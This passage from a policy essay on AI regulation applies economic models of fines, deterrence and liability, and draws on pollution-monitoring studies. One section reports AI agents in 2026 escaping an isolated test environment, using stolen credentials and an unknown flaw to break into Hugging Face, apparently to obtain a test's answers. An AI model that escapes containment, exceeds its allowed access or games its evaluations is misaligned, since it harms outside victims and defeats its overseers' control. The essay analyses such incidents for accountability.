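| Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 6 | 12 | 12 |

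When the tasks are independent, the data fine has no effect on behaviour effort, which stays at 6. When they help each other, the higher data fine raises behaviour effort from 12 to 14.67, and lowering that fine would make the model more dangerous. The data fine therefore causes the firm to neglect behaviour work only when the tasks compete. Strong competition can end behaviour work altogether, which happens under the original fines once *k* reaches 0.6.

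Whether the public gains from a lower data fine depends on how much harm each kind of effort prevents. Suppose a unit of data effort prevents harm of 10 and a unit of behaviour effort prevents harm of 14, with *k* at 0.5. The original fines produce a net benefit (harm prevented minus the firm's costs) of about 61. The lower data fine raises this to 72, and no other data fine would do better. If each expected penalty matched the harm, the firm would choose 4 units of data effort and 12 of behaviour effort, and the net benefit would be 104. This would require a behaviour fine of 140 at 10% detection. Lowering the data fine therefore recovers only about a quarter of the benefit lost by penalising behaviour too lightly.

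The example assumes that the firm knows its chances of detection, is risk-neutral and cares only about fines. It also assumes that each extra unit of effort reduces penalties by as much as the last, which overstates how much effort the firm would put into a data rule that it can satisfy completely.

### When safety tasks compete

Theory cannot determine the value of *k* for an AI company, but it is probably positive where the same people do both jobs. An engineer who understands how training data shapes a model could spend an afternoon tracing where a dataset came from or finding out why an agent deletes files, but not both. Hiring a paralegal to record data licences costs the company money but takes none of the engineers' time, and the paralegal could not have investigated the agent instead.

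A firm may find it harder to add management time than to expand a team. Executives who must sign off a data audit have less time to read about a failure that occurred twice in ten thousand test runs, and they tend to deal first with issues that carry a large and likely fine.

Safety tasks compete more for staff time when a deadline is close. A developer cannot recruit and train many new testers in the three weeks before a release, so existing staff must take time from other work to do extra documentation. Over two years, the developer can hire more people. A penalty might therefore displace a good deal of behaviour work when a rule is new, but very little later on. Scarce specialists are an exception, because one developer can hire them away from another without increasing the total number available.

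A company can also divide the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in their model, an employer with two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. A developer could likewise assign documentation and behaviour testing to different teams. But the result assumes that the employer can divide tasks freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is often impossible. For example, an employer can't make one worker responsible for a product's quality and another for its quantity. Separate teams also share a budget, so documentation and testing may still compete for funding.

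Data work and behaviour work can also support each other. A searchable index of training documents is expensive to build, but it may let engineers trace a harmful response to the examples behind it. This would make behaviour work cheaper, which corresponds to a negative *k*.

Filtering data can also help by changing how the model behaves. If a developer removes sexual images of children from its training data, the model may become less able to produce such images, even without further work on its behaviour. Recording where each file came from, by contrast, does not change the model.

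This direct benefit can outweigh a loss of behaviour effort. In the example with *k* = 0.5, suppose each unit of data effort also reduces behaviour risk half as much as a unit of behaviour effort does, and the authority gives the firm no credit for this. The combined protection against harmful behaviour is then 1.33 + 0.5 × 9.33 = 6 under the higher data fine and 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 under the lower one. The higher fine therefore makes the model safer if data effort is more than half as effective as behaviour effort at reducing behaviour risk, and more dangerous if it is less than half as effective. A data rule that rewards filtering could thus have the opposite effect from one that rewards record-keeping.

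### Choosing which rule to break

Penalties also influence which required step a developer skips if it is late with a release and can catch up by skipping one. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar choice for a factory that could release a small or a large amount of a pollutant, and for a kidnapper who could also kill the victim. Marginal deterrence occurs when a heavier penalty for the worse act leads the offender to choose the lesser one. If kidnapping and murder carried the same sentence and were equally likely to lead to an arrest, the law would give the kidnapper no reason to spare the victim.

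Suppose the late developer would gain 30 by skipping its data summary and 40 by skipping a test for dangerous behaviour. The fine for either is 50, and the authority detects a missing summary 50% of the time and a missing test 10% of the time. The expected penalties are 25 and 5, so the developer skips the test, which nets it 35, rather than the summary, which nets it 5. To make it prefer skipping the summary, the expected penalty for a missing test must exceed 35, which requires a fine above 350 at 10% detection or above 70 at 50% detection. Abolishing the fine for a missing summary would not be enough, because skipping the summary would net 30 and skipping the test would still net 35.

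Lower penalties for minor breaches also have a drawback. Polinsky and Shavell note that a schedule that rises steeply enough to discourage the worst acts may have to start too low to deter lesser ones. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) analyze this tradeoff and conclude that for less harmful acts, each increase in harm should raise the expected penalty by less than the harm itself, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For the most harmful acts, how much the expected penalty should rise with harm depends on what it costs to monitor people compared with prosecuting and punishing them.

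*Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019) models offenders who each choose how serious an offence to commit. In the model, those who gain most from breaking the law are drawn to the worst offences. The regulator does not know who these people are, cannot exceed a maximum penalty and detects every offence at the same rate.

Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that when people choose between offences and are equally likely to be caught for each, penalties should rise more steeply with harm. If the authority can set its enforcement effort separately for each offence, the best penalties are equal. Bond and Hagerty's *Preventing crime waves* (2009) explains that the law can then threaten the maximum penalty for every offence, while the authority discourages the worst ones by watching for them more closely. The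 case for graded fines therefore depends on equal chances of detection, which is a doubtful assumption for AI because a missing document is much easier to notice than a neglected risk.

The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for a missing training summary and for uncontrolled systemic risk. This could be sensible if the AI Office were more likely to detect neglect of systemic risk than a missing summary. If the missing summary is easier to detect, equal fines steer a developer that will break some rule towards neglecting systemic risk, which is the more dangerous breach.

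Bond and Hagerty also show why an authority may not be able to rely on closer monitoring. Hiring inspectors takes time, so an authority's capacity is fixed in the short run. In their model, two people decide whether to offend, and the authority can investigate only one of them. Each is less likely to be investigated if the other offends too, so the same law can lead to little crime or to a wave of it. During a wave, some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always does more good than harm, because it draws people away from severe ones. When crime is low, the same reduction is often harmful overall, because it tempts people who would otherwise have obeyed the law. A young AI regulator with few inspectors could face either situation, depending on how many developers miss their deadlines at once.

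Economists disagree about whether worse acts always deserve heavier penalties. The most general form of the model in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* does not imply that they do.

The available evidence is about criminals, not companies. Crinò and colleagues compared the sentences of inmates in American prisons for crimes committed between 1953 and 2003. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as that for attempted trespassing. Sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty, the study's proxy for a higher maximum punishment. They were also longer where policing was cheaper, and both differences were greater for severe crimes, as Mookherjee and Png's theory predicts. These correlations concern how states set penalties. They do not establish that steeper penalties made offenders choose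 milder crimes, let alone that fines would have this effect on a software company.

### Effort that moves between firms

For many AI products, a large developer trains a general-purpose model and a specialist firm adapts it for hospitals, law offices or banks. A penalty on the specialist can change how much safety work the developer does.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship as a game. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The developer then brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further before selling the product. The two firms share the revenue, which grows with the product's safety.

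In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to *x* at a cost of *x*², and the specialist raises it from *x* to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Revenue is *y*. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Both stop early because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, when it was already at 0.5. The specialist must meet this minimum to sell anything, so the developer can do no safety work and leave the specialist to meet it alone. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its whole cost of 0.06 and comes out slightly ahead. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies, but it goes no further than the law requires. The requirement therefore lowers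 the product's safety by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4.

The table follows from the formulas that Laufer and colleagues derive, with an equal split of revenue.

| Legal minimum | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
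| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below that range, the developer prefers to carry on as before. Above it, the law makes the product safer, but a high minimum for the specialist alone lets the developer take nearly all the profit, because the developer needs to do only enough to keep the specialist in business. If the minimum were above 2, both firms would give up the product.

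Legal duties on both firms can leave each better off than no law at all. Both would gain if both did more to improve safety, but the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking a promise to do so. The developer expects this and does less from the start. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a legal minimum raised safety and cut profits, so industry support for regulation would depend on which model is more accurate.

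The fuller version of the game adds performance, which safety work can make cheaper or more expensive to improve, through an interaction much like *k* in the earlier example. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs take the same squared form and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a law, some weak duty on the specialist reduces safety. In simulations, this problem persisted even when the firms could renegotiate their shares of the revenue. A duty on the developer alone never reduced safety.

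These results rest on strong assumptions. The regulator is assumed to measure safety exactly and always enforce the minimum, which rules out the low detection rates that weaken penalties in other settings. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, with no competitors who might offer a safer model. They also assume that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer omits. That may hold for a chatbot that must not give medical advice, because a specialist can filter out such advice. It is less plausible for a model that conceals what it is doing, because a small firm may be unable to correct that. If the specialist could not meet the minimum by itself, it could not sell its product, and the developer would have to do the safety work or lose the customer. Specialists can also undo a developer's safety work when they adapt a model, a possibility that Laufer and colleagues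 mention but leave out of their analysis.

The EU already regulates the developers of general-purpose models but has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, many of which specialists build, so it does not currently have the arrangement most likely to backfire. Once those duties apply, the Act will regulate both groups. In the model, regulating both can still reduce safety if the duties are too weak, so the outcome would depend on whether the standards for high-risk systems require more than firms already do.

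## Punishing conduct or punishing harm

If fines for poor records draw effort away from making models behave safely, legislators could drop those fines and make developers pay only for the damage their models do. Developers could then choose whichever precautions worked best. But they would have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because no company can pay for damage that costs more than the company is worth. Regulators can avoid that problem by fining unsafe conduct before anyone is hurt, provided they can tell which conduct is unsafe.

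### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

The law can intervene before an act, after it, or only once it has caused harm. A city can fence off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it, fine a hotel for operating without sprinklers, or let the victims of a fire sue the owner. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by this timing, by the type of sanction and by who brings the case. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) explains that the timing should depend on how the state's knowledge of the danger compares with the firm's, how likely a sanction is, how much the firm can pay, and what each method costs to administer.

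One of Shavell's examples shows how ability to pay affects deterrence. An act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit. If the state imposes a sanction only when harm occurs, someone with assets of 400 faces an expected penalty of at most 40 and goes ahead. The sanction deters only people with assets of at least 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the state instead always imposes a sanction of 100 for the act itself, it deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

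Economists call people or firms judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full penalty or damages and are therefore not fully deterred. An act-based sanction reduces this problem because everyone who takes the risk pays, including those who cause no harm. If one in ten causes harm, for example, the cost is spread over all ten, so each pays a smaller sum that more of them can afford.

The example assumes that the state catches every act. More generally, let *b* be the benefit of the act, *q* the chance that it causes harm, and *p* the chance that the state detects and proves the act. If courts always make those who cause harm pay, a harm-based sanction can deter only people with assets of at least *b* / *q*, while an act-based sanction can deter only people with assets of at least *b* / *p*. Fining the act can therefore deter poorer people than fining the harm only if *p* is larger than *q*.

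| Sanction | Chance of paying | Assets needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| For harm | 10% | 500 |
| For the act, always detected | 100% | 50 |
| For the act, detected half the time | 50% | 100 |
| For the act, detected one time in ten | 10% | 500 |

Suppose an AI developer can save €100 million by leaving out a safeguard, but doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that does €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €1 billion, ten times what the safeguard costs, so the developer should install it. The next table shows what the developer would decide if it had to pay only after a catastrophe.

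| Developer's worth | Expected payment | Does it install the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €2 million | No |
| €20 billion | €20 million | No |
| €100 billion | €100 million | Indifferent |
| €1 trillion | €1 billion | Yes |

A fine for omitting the safeguard would lead even the smallest of these developers to install it, if the law allowed a large enough fine. If the authority detected the omission 20% of the time, a fine just above €500 million would be enough, and a company worth €2 billion could pay that. But the AI Act caps the fine at €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, which is too low to change the decision even if detection were certain.

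The table also favors harm-based sanctions by counting a developer's whole value as money that victims could collect. Much of that value would disappear once the public learned that the company's model had caused a catastrophe. Insurance could add to what victims receive, but only up to the policy limit. A disaster large enough to disrupt the courts might prevent anyone from collecting anything.

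Shavell uses the same reasoning to explain why governments regulate theatres, nuclear plants and food producers instead of relying on lawsuits. A fire in a theatre could kill many people and cost far more than the owner has. Harm may also be hard to trace, as when someone develops cancer years after a radiation leak. In these cases, a fine for failing to take a precaution can work without being enormous. If a firm is certain to be fined for not having fire extinguishers that cost $1,000, a fine of slightly more than $1,000 is enough to make it buy them.

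### When the regulator knows too little

The extinguisher rule depends on officials knowing that extinguishers are worth their price. Shavell argues that harm-based sanctions become more attractive the less the state knows about a danger compared with the firm. If officials don't know how likely a passer-by is to step on an exposed electric wire, they cannot set the right fine for leaving it exposed. They can still make the owner pay for an injury, and the injury is evidence that the wire was dangerous.

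A regulator that misjudges the danger can set fines too high or too low. Suppose it believes that a training method has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and so fines every developer that uses the method 100.

- One developer gains 50 from the method and uses it carefully, so the true chance of harm is 2% and the expected harm is 20. The fine stops it, and society loses a net benefit of 30.
- Another gains 150 and is careless, so the true chance is 40% and the expected harm is 400. It pays the fine and continues, at a net loss to society of 250.

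A sanction of 1,000 for actual harm would correct both mistakes. The careful developer would face an expected sanction of 20 and carry on, while the careless one would face 400 and stop. The regulator would not need to know either probability. But both developers would have to know their own risks and have enough assets for the sanction to influence their decisions. If the state knows more than the firm, as when officials have learned that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers have not, Shavell's conclusion reverses and the state should act early.

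Regulators with limited knowledge have often made only the rules they are confident about. Fire codes require sprinklers and marked exits, but do not normally limit how much wood a hotel may keep in its basement. Shavell adds that authorities save money by checking installed devices and not regulating behaviour they would have to watch continuously, such as how safely people use barbecue grills. The same preference for checkable items worries critics of AI fines. Checking devices makes sense in fire safety because sprinklers put out fires whatever the hotel's staff are doing, but there is much less reason to think that a register of training data will keep an AI agent from attacking other people's computers.

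*Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (Wittman, 1977) described the choice as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs, and emphasised the cost of each. Police can measure a driver's speed more cheaply and easily than the extra danger it creates on a particular road. Where harm is easy to observe and trace, however, punishing it gives firms more freedom. A developer might be able to keep its agents inside a test environment equally well by isolating its computers for €2 million or by installing a monitor for €5 million. A rule that requires the monitor wastes €3 million, whereas a sanction for escapes lets the developer choose the cheaper method.

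Harm-based sanctions also give a firm a reason to limit the damage after it has made a mistake. Suppose agents escape because a safeguard was missing. A developer fined for the missing safeguard owes the same amount whatever it does next, but one that must pay for the damage owes less the sooner it ends the attack. A rule against causing harm also still applies when technology changes, while a list of forbidden training methods may be out of date before legislators can amend it.

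Punishing harm also requires fewer cases than punishing conduct. In Shavell's example, 1,000 risky acts would lead to about 100 cases under a harm-based sanction and 1,000 under an act-based one with full detection. For ordinary accidents such as car crashes, Shavell guesses that penalising all dangerous behaviour would multiply the number of cases at least a thousandfold. The caseload is a weaker objection to punishing conduct in frontier AI, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Inspectors could visit every company, but they could not watch every test.

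### Why frontier AI has both problems

The most advanced models could cause more damage than their developers can pay for, which favours punishing conduct. The state also knows much less than developers do about how those models behave and which safeguards work, which favours punishing harm. The usual remedy for either problem makes the other worse. Officials could wait for accidents to learn what is dangerous, but they would learn about a catastrophic risk too late to prevent the harm, and the responsible company could not pay for it. If they act early, they might fine developers for omitting precautions that do little good.

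Developers know much more than the state about their systems' risks, but their own knowledge is also poor. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the company had told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Yet OpenAI learned of the most serious incident from its victim. A developer that underestimates its own risk will do too little to prevent harm, even if it would have to pay for that harm. Liability gives it a reason to investigate the risk, but a weaker one once the possible damage exceeds what the company can lose.

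The ability-to-pay argument supports heavy fines only for omissions that make a catastrophe more likely, even if other omissions are easier for an auditor to check. Isolating a test environment and monitoring the agents inside it directly reduce the chance that they attack someone, while record-keeping alone does not.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to California, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

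The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, described the reported data loss as "fairly benign" but warned that agents could as easily have reached more sensitive targets.

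California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses the company of four main failures:

- It tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the protections it builds into its public products.
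- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
- It did not follow its own internal policies.
- It misled customers and the public about its safeguards and monitoring.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives a more specific example of the broken policies. The state alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, calls for.

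OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the stronger safeguards introduced since the attack. No court has yet decided whether the state's account is correct.

### Safeguards or damage

The state's case relies mainly on what OpenAI did and what it told people. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the penalties the state wants depend on the number of violations, regardless of the damage. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta stating the principle in similar terms at a press conference: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

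The state's other legal ground, public nuisance, depends more on harm. It covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Five datasets would be a weak basis for such a claim, so the state relies on possible future harm. According to Boone, the state argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. If the court accepts this, the danger created by poor safeguards could be enough for liability, even though the damage so far has been small.

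A sanction based purely on harm would have done little here. Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity. Under that doctrine, whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care. American courts have applied it to blasting with explosives. Victims would no longer need to prove that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, so courts would avoid much of the difficulty of judging technical precautions. But a developer would owe little if its agents stole only the answers to a test, and would be unable to pay if they caused a catastrophe.

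How people describe the attack also affects which trigger seems appropriate. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue", because investigations that focus on the model's behaviour may help the company build its defence. They want investigators to examine how the company designed the environment and what its managers decided. California similarly calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". On this view, a law can address dangerous model behaviour by punishing a company that knew about it and failed to contain it, without making the behaviour itself the trigger.

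The court would still have to decide which safeguards were adequate for a technology that judges know little about. California can partly avoid that question by comparing OpenAI's conduct with the company's own policies and public assurances. Because OpenAI wrote those policies, this approach uses the developer's superior knowledge. It also exposes a developer that promises continuous monitoring to more liability than one that promises nothing, so some companies may promise less.

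### Finding the breach through the harm

California is seeking to punish conduct, but its investigation began only after the attack became public. If nobody had noticed the break-in, the state might never have learned about the earlier warning signs. An act-based sanction deters better because it is more likely to be imposed. But if the authority discovers a missing safeguard only when harm follows, in Shavell's example it detects one act in ten, and a firm again needs assets of 500 to be deterred.

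Small incidents can still make punishment much more likely than if the state had to wait for a catastrophe. Suppose that when the developer saves €100 million by leaving out a safeguard, the omission leads to a visible minor escape 20% of the time and to a catastrophe 0.1% of the time. To deter the omission, a fine for the missing safeguard after any escape would have to exceed €500 million, which a developer worth €2 billion could pay. This works only if the same safeguard prevents both minor escapes and catastrophes, and if outsiders learn about the minor escapes. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed before the developer did, but a victim with weaker security might not have noticed at all.

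Shavell's account of who should enforce the law fits this pattern. Victims who can easily identify the person who harmed them should be able to sue, because the prospect of damages gives them a reason to bring what they know to court. Where people cannot observe or understand the danger, as with the inside of a nuclear plant, public officials need to look for it. Hugging Face could see an intrusion into its own systems, but it could not inspect OpenAI's test environment beforehand.

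### Fines, profits and court orders

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The total fine could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as one violation. The table multiplies $2,500 by two defendants. Headwaters Wire reports the figure of 17,600 actions from the complaint, and the figure of one million misled customers is an assumption.

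| What counts as one violation | Number | Total from both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer misled about safeguards | 1 million | $5 billion |

A court might not choose any of these methods. But if it does multiply penalties by the number of people misled, a developer could pay far more for false assurances than for the unsafe testing they concealed. The developer could avoid such a penalty by improving its safeguards or, more cheaply, by describing them more modestly.

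Taking away profits would avoid the problem of counting, but it is hard to say how much OpenAI earned from running its tests in a poorly secured environment. A competitor with stricter controls might have released a similar model some weeks later, and OpenAI's profit from those weeks is hard to measure. Developers therefore cannot easily predict what such a case would cost them. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that the law needs three changes before AI companies will answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

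California also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Four nonprofits are asking for court orders against five developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The incidents the nonprofits cite include unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

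Shavell considers court orders to stop an activity most useful against a firm that could do great harm and has few assets, because their effect does not depend on what the firm could pay afterwards. Courts usually have good information when they grant these orders, since the activity is often continuing and may already have caused harm. More than 80 losses of control would give a court some evidence, enough to justify an order to stop testing in the old environment, but a judge who allowed testing to resume would need to specify how secure the new environment must be.

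## What polluters do about emissions nobody measures

An authority can only penalise what it can detect, and we cannot predict from theory alone whether firms will let undetected failures get worse. The best evidence comes from pollution control, because researchers have sometimes measured emissions that regulators did not. Polluters and local governments responded in three ways. Some moved pollution to places where nobody measured it. Some gamed the measurements, so the official figures improved more than the environment did. Others reduced their pollution, sometimes by more than the law required.

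### Moving pollution somewhere else

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollutants such as tiny particles of dust and soot. If a monitor records too much pollution, the EPA can declare the whole county in breach, and the state must then impose stricter rules on factories there. A factory can often comply by installing a scrubber, which cleans exhaust gases by spraying them with water and chemicals but leaves the factory with dirty water. One power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality dumped the liquid waste into the Monongahela River.

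*Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) tested whether such cases were common, using data for 1992 to 2014 from a national register in which large plants report their yearly releases of 689 chemicals. States seemed to concentrate on plants close to the monitor that had recorded the breach, so Gibson counted a plant as regulated only if it stood within about a kilometre of such a monitor. Gibson then compared how emissions changed at regulated and unregulated plants. Regulated plants cut their particulate emissions to air by 38% and increased their releases into water by 105%.

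These percentages have different bases, because the average plant released about six times as much into the air as into water. A plant that had released 600 kilograms into the air and 100 into a river would cut its air emissions by 228 kilograms and raise its releases into the river by 105. A little under half of the reduction would reappear in the river, although a kilogram may do more or less harm there than in the air.

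Plants had a reason to prefer releasing pollutants into water because the rules for water were weaker. The Clean Water Act's list of priority pollutants had only 126 entries and omitted many chemicals in the register. State officials may also have contributed, because when they negotiate a plant's permit, they may care as much about whether they can monitor a technology as about how well it works.

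Companies also moved pollution between plants. When a state regulated one plant, air emissions at the same company's plants in unregulated counties rose by 13% in an earlier version of Gibson's paper, or 11% in the version published in 2019. The increase per plant was small, but the average regulated company had 21 such plants and only 1.4 regulated ones. Gibson calculated that its regulated plants cut emissions by 4,772 pounds a year and the others added 2,740, which offset 57% of the reduction. Using the 11% figure lowers the offset to about 49%. The shift may still have reduced the damage to health, because the receiving counties had cleaner air and, on average, a third as many people.

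The main weakness is the data in the register, because companies usually report estimates from engineering models rather than measurements, and smaller plants do not report at all. Few plants were close enough to a monitor with readings above the limit to count as regulated, and the increase in water pollution is not statistically significant at some other cut-off distances. However, Gibson found no such increase at plants that released nothing into the air and so had no air pollution to shift into water.

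Greenstone had earlier tested the same idea using data on the iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997 and found almost no support for it. The Act's rules reduced releases into the air and into all other media by roughly equal amounts. Gibson attributes the difference in results to Greenstone's method, which treated every plant in an offending county as regulated. This would average the large responses of a few plants with those of many plants that had no reason to respond. When Gibson applied the same method to the newer data, the effects largely disappeared.

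The choice of industry cannot easily explain the disagreement, because Gibson estimated an especially large increase in water pollution, 219%, in primary metals, which include iron and steel. But those plants cut their air emissions by only 4%, which left them little pollution to move into the water, so this result fits Gibson's explanation poorly. The estimates for single industries rest on few plants, and Gibson calls the differences between them only suggestive.

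Soliman's study of the Act's ozone rules, *Intrafirm Leakage*, supports the finding about sister plants. It found that companies with several plants increased emissions at unregulated ones and moved some plants out of regulated areas. Together these shifts fully offset the reductions at regulated plants. The shifts were strongest among highly productive companies and in industries whose products can be traded over long distances.

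However, neither study measured effort. The plants in Gibson's study moved pollution from air to water, partly because scrubbers turn one kind of waste into another, and the companies may have moved production as well. The figures would look similar whether a plant manager neglected the river because air pollution took up all their time, as in the multitask model, or considered both and chose to pollute the river because it was cheaper.

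### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Local governments, like firms, can respond to penalties, and a study of American air monitors suggests that some did so by timing their efforts to the days when pollution was measured. Measuring particulates requires staff to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure only every sixth day, on dates it publishes a year ahead. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so the arrangement saves roughly $12 million a year across some 600 sites.

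*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare particulate pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of the cycle, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Factories, traffic and weather have no natural six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause.

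Several comparisons strengthen that conclusion:

- Sites that took measurements every day showed no six-day pattern.
- Nor did more than 800 sites that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit.
- At 490 sites that the authorities closed, the gap disappeared after closure.

Pollution at the closed sites rose on what would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on other days. People had therefore been reducing pollution on monitoring days without increasing it on the rest. The public got slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the official readings exaggerated how clean the air was overall.

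The gap was largest when a county had the most to lose. It exceeded 7% after a month in which pollution had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared after months with clean air. If a 7% gap lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.8 would record about 14.9 and appear to comply. Counties that broke the limit could lose federal highway money, and their factories faced tighter permits.

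Factories are unlikely to have coordinated this, because they do not normally see the previous month's readings. Local agencies do, and they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the warnings.

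Polluters also need to be able to adjust their production. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily postpone some work. Coal power plants emit more, but they often run around the clock, and slowing down for a day would be expensive.

The satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures particles in the whole column of air, including those far above the ground. It cannot identify who cut their emissions, so the evidence that somebody responded to the calendar is much stronger than the evidence that local governments organised the response.

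Agencies can also stop measuring. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors were more likely to be out of action when local governments had issued air-quality alerts based on their forecasts. Among more than 1,300 American monitors, they found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas that showed this pattern. The study, published in a journal in 2026, considers satellite data as a remedy, since local agencies cannot switch satellites off.

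Polluted cities in China may also try to influence the companies that run their air monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines contracts between cities and the outside companies that operate their monitoring stations. Cities could not choose the company, but they could buy other services from it. After a reform, officials young enough for promotion arranged more of these contracts, while the reform had no such effect among officials aged 58 and over. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed. The timing suggests that some cities were buying better readings, though a city might also sign contracts and clean up its air during the same campaign.

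Automatic monitoring makes pollution figures harder to falsify, but it may lead companies to manipulate other figures instead. *E vs G* (2025) proposes that Chinese polluters under automatic monitoring faced more scrutiny and had more reason to manipulate their reported earnings. If so, measuring their pollution better would have made their earnings reports less reliable.

### Cars that do well in the laboratory

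European carmakers went much further than American counties in improving a measurement without improving the thing it was meant to measure. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limit became law in 2009, and enforcement began in 2012. No manufacturer met it in 2007, and companies that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began taxing cars according to their official emissions.

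The official figure came from a laboratory test in which a driver followed a fixed series of speeds with the car on rollers. Manufacturers paid the testing companies and could exploit loopholes in the rules by taping over gaps in the bodywork, taking off side mirrors, over-inflating the tyres and removing optional equipment to save weight. They could also tune an engine to perform especially well at the test speeds.

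*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared cars' fuel consumption in laboratory tests with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought. The data came from a company's fuel cards, which recorded each purchase and the car's mileage, and covered 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers after unreliable entries were removed. Cars that first appeared in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For 2014 models, the gap was almost 55%, so a car officially rated at 3.8 litres per 100 kilometres would use about 5.9 on the road.

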